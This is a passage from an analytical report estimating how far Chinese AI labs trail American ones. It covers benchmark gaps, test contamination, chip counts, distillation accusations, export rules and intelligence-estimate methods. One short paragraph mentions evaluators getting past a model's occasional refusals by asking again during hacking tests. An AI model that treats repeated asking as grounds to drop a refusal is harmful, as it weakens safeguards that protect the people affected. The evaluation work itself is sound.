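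| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | late 2026 | many skills | combined index | 47 points against 65 |

The last two rows conflict most. On LiveBench the best Chinese model is 3% behind, and on the Artificial Analysis index the best is 28% behind. The rows compare different models on different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Neither percentage converts directly into months. Rankings are even harder to convert, because a model's rank can fall when other companies release new models. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September for this reason, according to The Korea Times.

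Stanford's 2.7% figure depends on a rating scale whose zero is arbitrary. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or about 2.7% of 1,464. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. A more useful reading is that, on the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the leader's reply about 56% of the time. That slight preference is weak evidence about which model could carry out a cyberattack on a power company.

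The sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* concluded from CAISI's report on V4 Pro that the gap was growing, but CAISI described a lead of roughly eight months and did not say that it was growing. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 is longer than UK AISI's for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. One likely reason is that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from before those jumps, and UK AISI warned that its result did not indicate whether open models would soon repeat them. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, so the four-month average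 from early 2026 may also be out of date.

The estimates in months agree moderately well. Most estimates of the overall lag are six to eight months, with shorter lags on short hacking tasks and longer lags on long simulated attacks. The estimates are not all independent, however, because UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* takes its gap of four to eight months between open and closed models from outside data.

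### How tests go wrong

A model that has trained on a test's questions will do better on that test than on new tasks of the same kind. Evaluators call this contamination, and it makes the gap with the rival look smaller than it is. Developers can get a similar effect without seeing the questions by tuning a model for the style of well-known benchmarks. Clark (2026) found Kimi K3 brittle and suspected, in *Import AI 465*, that it had been tuned this way. His remark is an impression rather than a measurement, and he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot.

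Held-out tests are the usual remedy, but they can leak. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so their developers never see the questions. It reaches American models through online services, so it sends the questions to outside servers. If any company learned from the questions, it would more likely be an American one, which would make the American lead look longer than it is. There is no sign that this has happened.

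Weak elicitation has the same effect on the lead. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that get the best work out of a model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5–10% higher with a prompt that Z.ai supplied. That is a big difference near a test's ceiling, where falling from 98% to 93% cuts the odds of success from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1. If mathematics were the only domain, that fall would lower a model's rating by more than 200 points on CAISI's scale. CAISI used the prompt, but there may be an equivalent for hacking that nobody has found. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best from them. A foreign intelligence service using the same models would probably make that effort.

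A token limit can also stop a model before it has done its best. A success rate that is still rising at the limit is a sign of this. UK AISI checked for it by raising the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, using a larger set of tasks. Each open model still matched the same American models.

The same number of tokens costs much less with V4 Pro than with Opus 4.6, however. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts are useless if V4 Pro gets stuck at the same step every time, but if it sometimes gets through, a comparison at equal tokens understates the threat.

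Safeguards mostly distort the scores of American models. If an evaluator carelessly records a refusal as a lack of ability, the American lead will look smaller than it is. Even with the companies' outer safeguards, such as request filters, switched off for CAISI's tests, the models themselves could still refuse. Refusals are easy to find in test records, and UK AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

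None of these remedies helps with models that only the laboratory can test. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate, reasoning that American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

### CAISI's interest in the result

DeepSeek has an interest in looking close to the frontier, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick's remarks are promotional, and a legislator should ignore them and look at the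 scores.

CAISI's own summaries can also understate a model's gains. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking calls the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1 across all domains, in particular hacking and mathematics. But the report's table shows the largest gains in those two domains. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher on one of the two hacking tests, no higher on the other, and about seven points higher on each mathematics test.

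Still, a reader can catch this only because CAISI published the table. It also publishes its formula, budgets and settings, and anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it could not drop a test after seeing that DeepSeek had done well on it. Its findings do not all favour American companies. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI, using its own hacking tasks, matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did, although the two institutes work closely together.

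Even after making a commitment in advance, an evaluator can still choose tests on which it expects its own side to do well. Secrecy makes this harder to check, because outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, one of the three tests on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind Opus 4.6. But V4 Pro trailed by about as much on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were written outside the government by the ARC Prize Foundation.

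## Estimating what a rival has not released

CAISI can test a Chinese model only after its developer has released it. To judge what the developer might be withholding, analysts must use indirect evidence, such as how many chips it could use, what it could copy from other companies' models, and whether its buildings, purchases or staff suggest a bigger project than it admits to. Chips get most of the attention because a very large training run needs many of them and American companies design the best ones.

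### Counting the chips

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that has needed an American licence for export to China since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI's method, which divides each chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. A Chinese company can use chips that were made in China, imported legally or smuggled in, or it can rent computing power from data centres abroad.

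Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The estimate already includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, so the assumption about foreign memory changes the estimate about fourfold.

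SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend line. Both this estimate and the previous, far less alarming one could be right, because a die is only the bare piece of silicon and is no use for AI until someone packages it with memory.

Many of the people who quote figures for Huawei have a stake in them. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, as Tom's Hardware reported, and it wants customers to believe it can replace Nvidia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls, cites figures for Huawei of 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Five months earlier, Chhabra (2025) told senators on Anthropic's behalf, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that the best American-designed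 chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones and probably a hundred times as numerous. Multiplied together, those ratios put Chinese output at about 0.25% of American output, a sixteenth of the 4% that Anthropic later cited for 2026, though the two statements cover different years and different sets of chips.

Legal chip imports should be the easiest part to count, since nobody needs to hide them, but published totals often combine them with domestic chips. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from the two sources together by the end of 2025.

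Smuggled chips are harder to count. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the same date. Investigators miss many shipments, so Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Smuggling would explain the difference, although two customs services can also classify the same goods differently. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, drew partly on 132 online advertisements for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called that evidence patchy, and sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

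Rented capacity is the least certain of the four. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that were not for rent, which leaves about nine million. Customers worldwide share that capacity, so nine million is an upper bound on Chinese use, and probably a very loose one. The cloud companies know more, but they have little commercial reason to publish their customer lists.

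Small errors in a large total also matter when an estimate is what is left after subtracting other amounts from that total. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its count of the world's AI chips by around a million H100-equivalents. The mistake was about 5% of the total but larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China.

ChinaTalk counted chips from all four sources and got a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. To check that total, a second analyst estimated how much computing power China's AI industry would need for its known workloads and got 2.8 million. The second analyst already knew the first figure and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, which weakens the agreement as a check.

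### From chips to a trained model

Many of China's chips are busy serving customers, and those that are free for training don't all run well. An analyst therefore multiplies the total by the share that could go to training and by an efficiency factor:

effective training chips = (domestic + legal imports + smuggled + rented) × training share × efficiency

In the invented example below, the high end of every range is twice the low end. The first three rows roughly match Epoch AI's estimates, and the range for rented chips is a guess that brings the total close to ChinaTalk's.

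| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Legal imports | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 900,000 |
| Rented abroad | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 1,850,000 | 3,700,000 |
| Share available for training | 20% | 40% |
| Efficiency, compared with a well-run H100 cluster | 50% | 100% |
| Effective training chips | 185,000 | 1,480,000 |

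After the analyst adds the four sources, the high total is still twice the low one. Multiplying by the training share raises that ratio to four, and multiplying by efficiency raises it to eight. With Epoch AI's actual range for smuggling, the final ratio would be about ten.

A factor of eight assumes that every error goes the same way. Suppose instead that the errors in the total, the share and the efficiency are unrelated, and that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the errors are also lognormal, a common assumption for quantities that multiply, the combined 90% range spans a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, from roughly 290,000 to 950,000 chips. But a government with a secret project would try to hide the chips and disguise their use. Both would push the estimate down, so the narrower range may be least reliable for secret projects, where it matters most.

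Even American companies' training share is hard to estimate. Qian reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining, the first and broadest stage, took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026, while post-training will grow from about 5% to 55%. An analyst who looks only for one large pretraining run could miss most of the training.

Chinese chips perform worse in practice than their peak speeds suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR, which wants to keep the export controls. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers who can get Western chips to prefer them for at least the next few years.

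The last step is to convert chips into operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. Over a hundred days, the low estimate in the table gives about 6 × 10²⁶ operations and the high one about 5 × 10²⁷. Even the low figure is about 160 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1 and close to the estimate for Grok 4. Under either estimate, Chinese companies would therefore have enough computing power between them for a run of that size, but a national total can't establish whether any one company could bring enough of it together.

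### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of a Chinese model is DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3, the base model for R1. As far as anyone can tell, the figure is accurate, but people have misread it ever since DeepSeek published it. In the V3 technical report, DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that the result covered the final training run but not earlier research and experiments.

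At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 2.8 million chip-hours come to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Epoch AI presumably relied on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so the match shows that the figures are consistent but does not independently verify them.

When R1 came out, many people took the $5.6 million to be the cost of creating a frontier model from scratch and compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. The figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the later training that turned V3 into R1. It also leaves out the cost of a data centre, because it prices the chips for one training run at a rental rate of $2 an hour. The figure doesn't show that chip controls are pointless or that almost anyone could build a frontier model in secret, as a reader who took it for the full cost might conclude. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek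 must have a huge hidden stock of chips, as a reader who dismissed it as a lie might conclude.

A later advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), raises a different objection. It calls the $5.6 million figure misleading for omitting the cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. That may be true, but the advisory's own list of models supports it only weakly. Of the twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, most came out after R1, and one, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, after the period had ended. Models released after R1 could have helped only with updates to V3 and R1, whose cost the $5.6 million was never claimed to cover. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the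 original versions.

### Copying from the leader

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's replies, saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already run the experiments needed to produce those replies. Analysts who rely on chip counts will therefore underestimate how capable a laboratory's models are if it distils a lot.

Copying also makes a laboratory's progress depend on what others release. Suppose a rival needs four months to learn a skill from an American model once it can send requests to the model. If the American developer releases the model three months after finishing it, the rival's true lag in that skill is seven months. If the developer waits nine months, the lag grows to 13 months, although the rival works as fast as before. A laboratory that depended mainly on copying would also be unlikely to have a secret model far better than the ones it could copy,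 whereas one with a strong research programme of its own could have such a model.

It therefore matters a good deal how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers who hid where the requests came from. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction, which means a probability of 55–80% if they used "likely" as the ODNI directive defines it.

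Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions developers use in pretraining, but they could matter greatly in post-training, where a smaller number of good examples can have a large effect. A list of the models a company queried does not show how much it gained from each. For instance, the agencies said Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5 could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's training.

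The firmest denials came from China's Commerce Ministry, which called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The companies said much less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

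Moonshot had answered an earlier round of accusations in July, when it told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that some outside researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. But a model can have a new architecture and still learn from another model's replies. In November, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed the company, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The Business Times published the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The anonymous source's claim is not proof, but it contradicts Moonshot's account more directly than the agencies' list does.

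The evidence as a whole suggests that several Chinese companies have probably distilled American models on a large scale, but it doesn't establish that they needed to do so to come close. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further on the day the advisory came out. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said. His conclusion would follow only if Chinese companies did nothing except distill.

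### The rental rule and the delayed models

Until November 2026, American law controlled the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the centre will give a company headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies anywhere in the world and can cover chips already installed. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027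 to get permission, and that BIS will decide case by case.

The limit is low for a frontier laboratory. At the same efficiency as before, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform as many operations as R1's training used, and more than 40 years to match Grok 4's.

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Reuters reported delays at two leading Chinese laboratories. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the rental rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes'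 *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

The rule cannot have caused much of Z.ai's existing delay because it had been in force for only a week. The forecasts for 2027 rest on anonymous sources and on an assumption about how many licences BIS will grant. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare data-centre capacity in Asia, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving. That supports the claim that the rule is having an effect, but not any particular estimate in months.

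Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would work faster, because they interfere with the post-training of smaller updates, while limits on rented computing power would do more damage to the pretraining of flagship models. Z.ai's releases fit this so far. In November it released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects the effect to vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

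The rule helps estimators because BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers. ChinaTalk had argued that without such checks the American government could not know how China uses its compute. But the rule also gives Chinese companies a new reason to rent through intermediaries, so estimators may have to treat some capacity that was once legal and fairly visible as smuggled.

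### Talent, electricity and data

Qian argues that China's engineers, power stations and data are not good evidence about the frontier over the period that matters for a slowdown, though people who think China is about to catch up often cite them.

She cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories offer about an eighth of the pay that American ones do and less computing power for experiments, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese-language text makes up about 1.1% of web content, and much of what Chinese people write is inside apps that outside developers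 can't search. Laboratories in both countries therefore pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Chhabra takes China's talent and electricity supply much more seriously, and thinks China meaningfully lags only in chips. He told the senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. He also said that China keeps 80–100% more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% on American regional grids. On talent, he argued that China's large supply of home-grown graduates makes it less vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in international recruitment.

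His point about graduates is a fair reply to Qian's figures. Her 87 researchers had already moved to America by 2019, so we can learn little from them about people who never left China. DeepSeek's small staff is also ambiguous evidence, because a company that gets close to the frontier with a twentieth of the people may have unusually good ones. The two disagree less about electricity than it seems, since both regard chips as the main constraint today. Spare power would become more valuable if chips became plentiful. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. Qian's conclusion is therefore sound for the next year or two but weaker for the end of the decade.

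Chhabra has a reason to stress China's other strengths. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, and those strengths make chips look like China's only constraint. Qian is arguing against people who cite China as a reason not to regulate. Even if Chhabra is right about all these advantages, they change too slowly to show whether a laboratory made a breakthrough last month.

### Looking for a secret project

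An intelligence agency that suspected a secret project would look for more specific signs.

| Sign | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | new data centres, cooling equipment and power lines | what the chips are doing; chips in ordinary or rented buildings |
| Power use | roughly how many chips a site is running | whether they are training a secret model or serving customers |
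| Hiring | a new interest in some skill; a group of specialists moving to one employer | staff who change projects inside a company |
| Procurement | large orders for chips, memory or cooling | purchases through shell companies or smugglers |
| Published papers | methods a laboratory had some months ago | methods it considers worth hiding |
| Human sources and intercepted messages | plans, test results, the existence of a model | whatever the source cannot see; deliberate deception |

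Physical signs would make a secret project fairly easy to find if it depended on enormous computing power. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling might double that. A run on 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and a satellite would have a good chance of spotting the building and its power supply. DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours amount to only about 2,000 chips running for two months. They would draw around three megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply without anybody outside noticing. A secret project that relied on a better method instead of enormous computing power might leave no physical trace at all.

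A company could hide even a large project in a known data centre. If it raised the share of its chips used for training from 20% to 40%, the building would look the same. A detailed power record might help reveal the change, because customers' demand tends to rise and fall during the day while a training run continues through the night. But much of post-training involves having the model write answers and grading them, which could look a lot like serving customers from the outside.

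Power readings are also hard to convert into compute without knowing which chips a data centre uses. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its processors to make up for their individual weakness, and it draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Better records may become available outside China, as Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

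Hiring and papers are easy to track, but a laboratory controls what it reveals through both. It can keep a job advertisement vague or hold a paper back for a year. If a productive team suddenly stops publishing, it could be working in secret, have moved to another company or have had a run of failed experiments. Procurement records are harder to control because suppliers keep copies, and prosecutors and journalists found many of the smuggled chips through those copies.

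Only someone with access to the model or its test results can say how good it is. One well-placed employee could tell an agency more than satellite images could, but might know only one team's work. The people who talked to Reuters about Z.ai and Moonshot were human sources of this kind, and they supplied a parameter count and likely release dates, which no photograph would have shown. None of them said how well GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 would perform, and they may not have known, because the training was unfinished.

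## Turning the evidence into a government estimate

Before a president or a legislator can use the test results, chip counts and secret reports, someone has to combine them into a judgement. In the United States, the most formal judgement of this kind is a national intelligence estimate, which the intelligence agencies write jointly. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who work for the director of national intelligence, manages the process.

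### From a question to an agreed text

A senior official, a military commander or a committee of Congress can ask for an estimate, and the council can also start one itself. The council first writes terms of reference, which set out the exact questions and who will draft the answers. If the terms ask only how far ahead the United States is in AI, an official considering a pause may get a good estimate of the lag but not of the catch-up time, which is needed for the decision.

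The analysts then gather what the agencies already know and ask for more collection where they see gaps. AI is unusually difficult because estimating a lead requires information about American companies as well as foreign ones, and the agencies exist to study foreign countries. American law restricts what they may collect about American companies, so they depend on what those companies or CAISI will tell them. Even an analyst with an excellent source inside DeepSeek may not know how its work compares with OpenAI's latest.

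One or more analysts write a draft, and representatives of the agencies go through it line by line. The agencies bring different evidence and expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts messages, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces, and the Department of Energy knows a lot about supercomputers. The heads of the agencies approve the final text at a meeting that the director chairs. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the text or in a footnote. Without that option, the easiest way to reach agreement would be to make the wording too vague for anyone to object to.

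The 2015 ODNI directive that fixes the terms for likelihood also sets standards for reasoning. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain whether a judgement has changed from earlier analysis. In an estimate of Chinese AI, a released model's test score is evidence, but the claim that its developer has nothing much better in the laboratory is usually an assumption, and the analyst should label it as one. The directive also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, so analysts may not shape a judgement to support a policy.

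### The orders to watch foreign AI

Agencies have many targets, so how much they collect on foreign AI depends on what presidents and Congress ask of them. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden gave his National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review intelligence priorities, to improve how agencies identify foreign threats to the American AI industry. The review was more about espionage and sabotage than about the quality of foreign models. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the memorandum in place. But a president can easily replace a memorandum, and the White House issued another one in June 2026, so the 2024 text is poor evidence of what the agencies must do now.

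The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, addresses the question much more directly. It recommends that the government prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, with CAISI and the Department of Energy involved alongside the intelligence agencies. It also recommends regularly comparing how far American and foreign security services have adopted AI. These are a president's recommendations to his own departments, and courts could not enforce them.

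Congress can create duties that outlast a president. Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021, for example, requires the intelligence agencies to publish an annual threat assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). But the assessment has to cover worldwide threats, and the agencies could presumably do that without estimating anyone's lead in AI. Congress has also banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to The Cipher Brief. Even so, the government tested the company's V4 Pro model some months later through CAISI, which is not part of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

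### What the 2026 threat assessment contains

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. ODNI and the National Intelligence Council coordinated it, and the CIA, NSA, DIA and FBI took part, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026). The assessment covers topics from fentanyl to quantum computers and concentrates on the coming year, so it has much less room for Chinese AI than a dedicated estimate would.

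Its main public judgement on the subject is that China is "the most capable competitor in this field" and aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to Gabbard's prepared remarks in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In the next sentence, she warns that widespread use of AI carries risks. As published, that sentence begins "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", which seems to be missing a "not".

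Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes US intelligence agencies describing China as "driving AI adoption at scale" with its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The agencies also warn that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American advantages.

Neither Gabbard's remarks nor these passages estimate how many months China is behind. China could be the most capable competitor whether it was two months or two years behind. The passage on adoption covers how widely China uses AI and omits chips, which matter more to the frontier than anything it lists. The 2030 date is a goal the Chinese government itself announced in 2017, and the passages don't estimate how likely China is to meet it.

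The 2025 edition gave no better answer, but its wording was different.

| Subject | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| China's aim | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | China aims to become the global AI leader by 2030; no likelihood in Gabbard's remarks |
| AI in war | Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones | AI has influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts |
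| AI and disinformation | China's armed forces likely planned to use language models to create fake news | no meaningful mention |
| Place in the report | less prominent | part of a separate section on technology, the first of its kind |

The 2025 wording on China comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and the rest of that column mostly from Defense One. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, identified the separate technology section as new. On ODNI's scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95–99%. In 2025 the phrase described whether China had a strategy, but a hurried reader could easily take it as the probability that China would overtake the United States.

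Readers can also add certainty that the agencies did not express. Gabbard's prepared remarks mention an extortion campaign in August 2025 in which unnamed "cyber actors" used an AI tool against hospitals, governments and religious institutions. Defense One, reporting on the hearing, called the operation "China-run". Gabbard may have departed from her text, but anyone citing the case as evidence of Chinese capability needs better support for that attribution.

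Most of the published criticism is about other omissions. Kozlowskyj points out that the assessment does not name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that it understates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. These are fair complaints about a threat report, but addressing them would not help a legislator judge how long the country could safely pause.

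### Combining the errors

A dedicated estimate could give that legislator a range. This example uses invented figures to show how an analyst might calculate one. Suppose the analyst's best estimate is that China's true lag, including unreleased models, is eight months. Noise in the benchmark results, the choice of tests, and the unknown release delays on both sides could each make this wrong. The analyst judges that the error from each has a standard deviation of two months. If an error follows the usual bell curve, it is smaller than its standard deviation about two-thirds of the time.

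The standard deviations of unrelated errors do not simply add up, because the errors will often partly cancel. Their squares do:

total standard deviation = √(2² + 2² + 2²) = √12 ≈ 3.5 months

A lag of three months is five months, or 1.44 standard deviations, below the best estimate. On a bell curve, the chance of a lag of three months or less is about 7%. An analyst who counted only the benchmark noise would put three months at 2.5 standard deviations below the best estimate and get a chance of 0.6%, in effect wrongly telling the legislator that a very close race was practically impossible.

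The errors may be related. A Chinese company that cares a great deal about publicity might tune its models for famous benchmarks, which would make the measured lag too short. It might also release each model as soon as it can, leaving little in reserve, so the true lag would again be longer than the analyst assumed. With a secretive company, both errors would go the other way. If the analyst doesn't know which kind of company this is, the two errors therefore tend to go in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between each pair of errors, the total becomes √(12 + 24ρ).

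| Errors counted | Standard deviation | 90% range for the lag | Chance of under 3 months | Chance that the rival is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benchmark noise only | 2 months | 5 to 11 months | 0.6% | almost none |
| all three, unrelated | 3.5 months | 2 to 14 months | 7% | 1% |
| all three, ρ = 0.5 | 4.9 months | 0 to 16 months | 15% | 5% |
| all three, ρ = 1 | 6 months | −2 to 18 months | 20% | 9% |

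A negative lag means that the rival is ahead. Errors that tended to offset each other would narrow the range instead.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are as likely to lengthen the lag as to shorten it. If American companies hold back their models for two months longer than Chinese companies do, and the analyst has not allowed for this, the central estimate should be ten months instead of eight. The chance of a lag under three months then falls from 7% to 2%. If Chinese companies hold theirs back for two months longer, it rises to 19%. Better testing that cut the benchmark noise from two months to half a month, roughly what CAISI achieved with V4 Pro, would only lower the chance from 7% to 4%, because the other two errors would remain.

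Agreement between agencies can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose three agencies each estimate eight months with a standard deviation of 3.5. If their errors were independent, averaging the estimates would reduce the standard deviation to 3.5/√3, or two months, and the chance of a close race would drop back to 0.6%. But if all three relied on the same CAISI report, the average would be no more accurate than any one of them, and the chance would still be 7%.

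Official wording loses some of this detail. On ODNI's scale, 7% and 15% are both "very unlikely", although the second is about twice the first. Compromise between agencies can also hide disagreement. Suppose one agency estimates the lag at eight months and another, which suspects a hidden model, estimates five. With the same standard deviation, the second agency's chance of a lag under three months is 28%, which counts as "unlikely". If they compromise on 6.5 months, the chance is 16% and the agreed text will say "very unlikely", leaving out the second agency's warning unless a footnote records it.

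In official wording, the original estimate would be that a lag of under three months is very unlikely, with low confidence stated separately. The government could reasonably publish the 7% as well, as long as readers know that the three standard deviations used to calculate it are judgements.

### Pressures on the estimate

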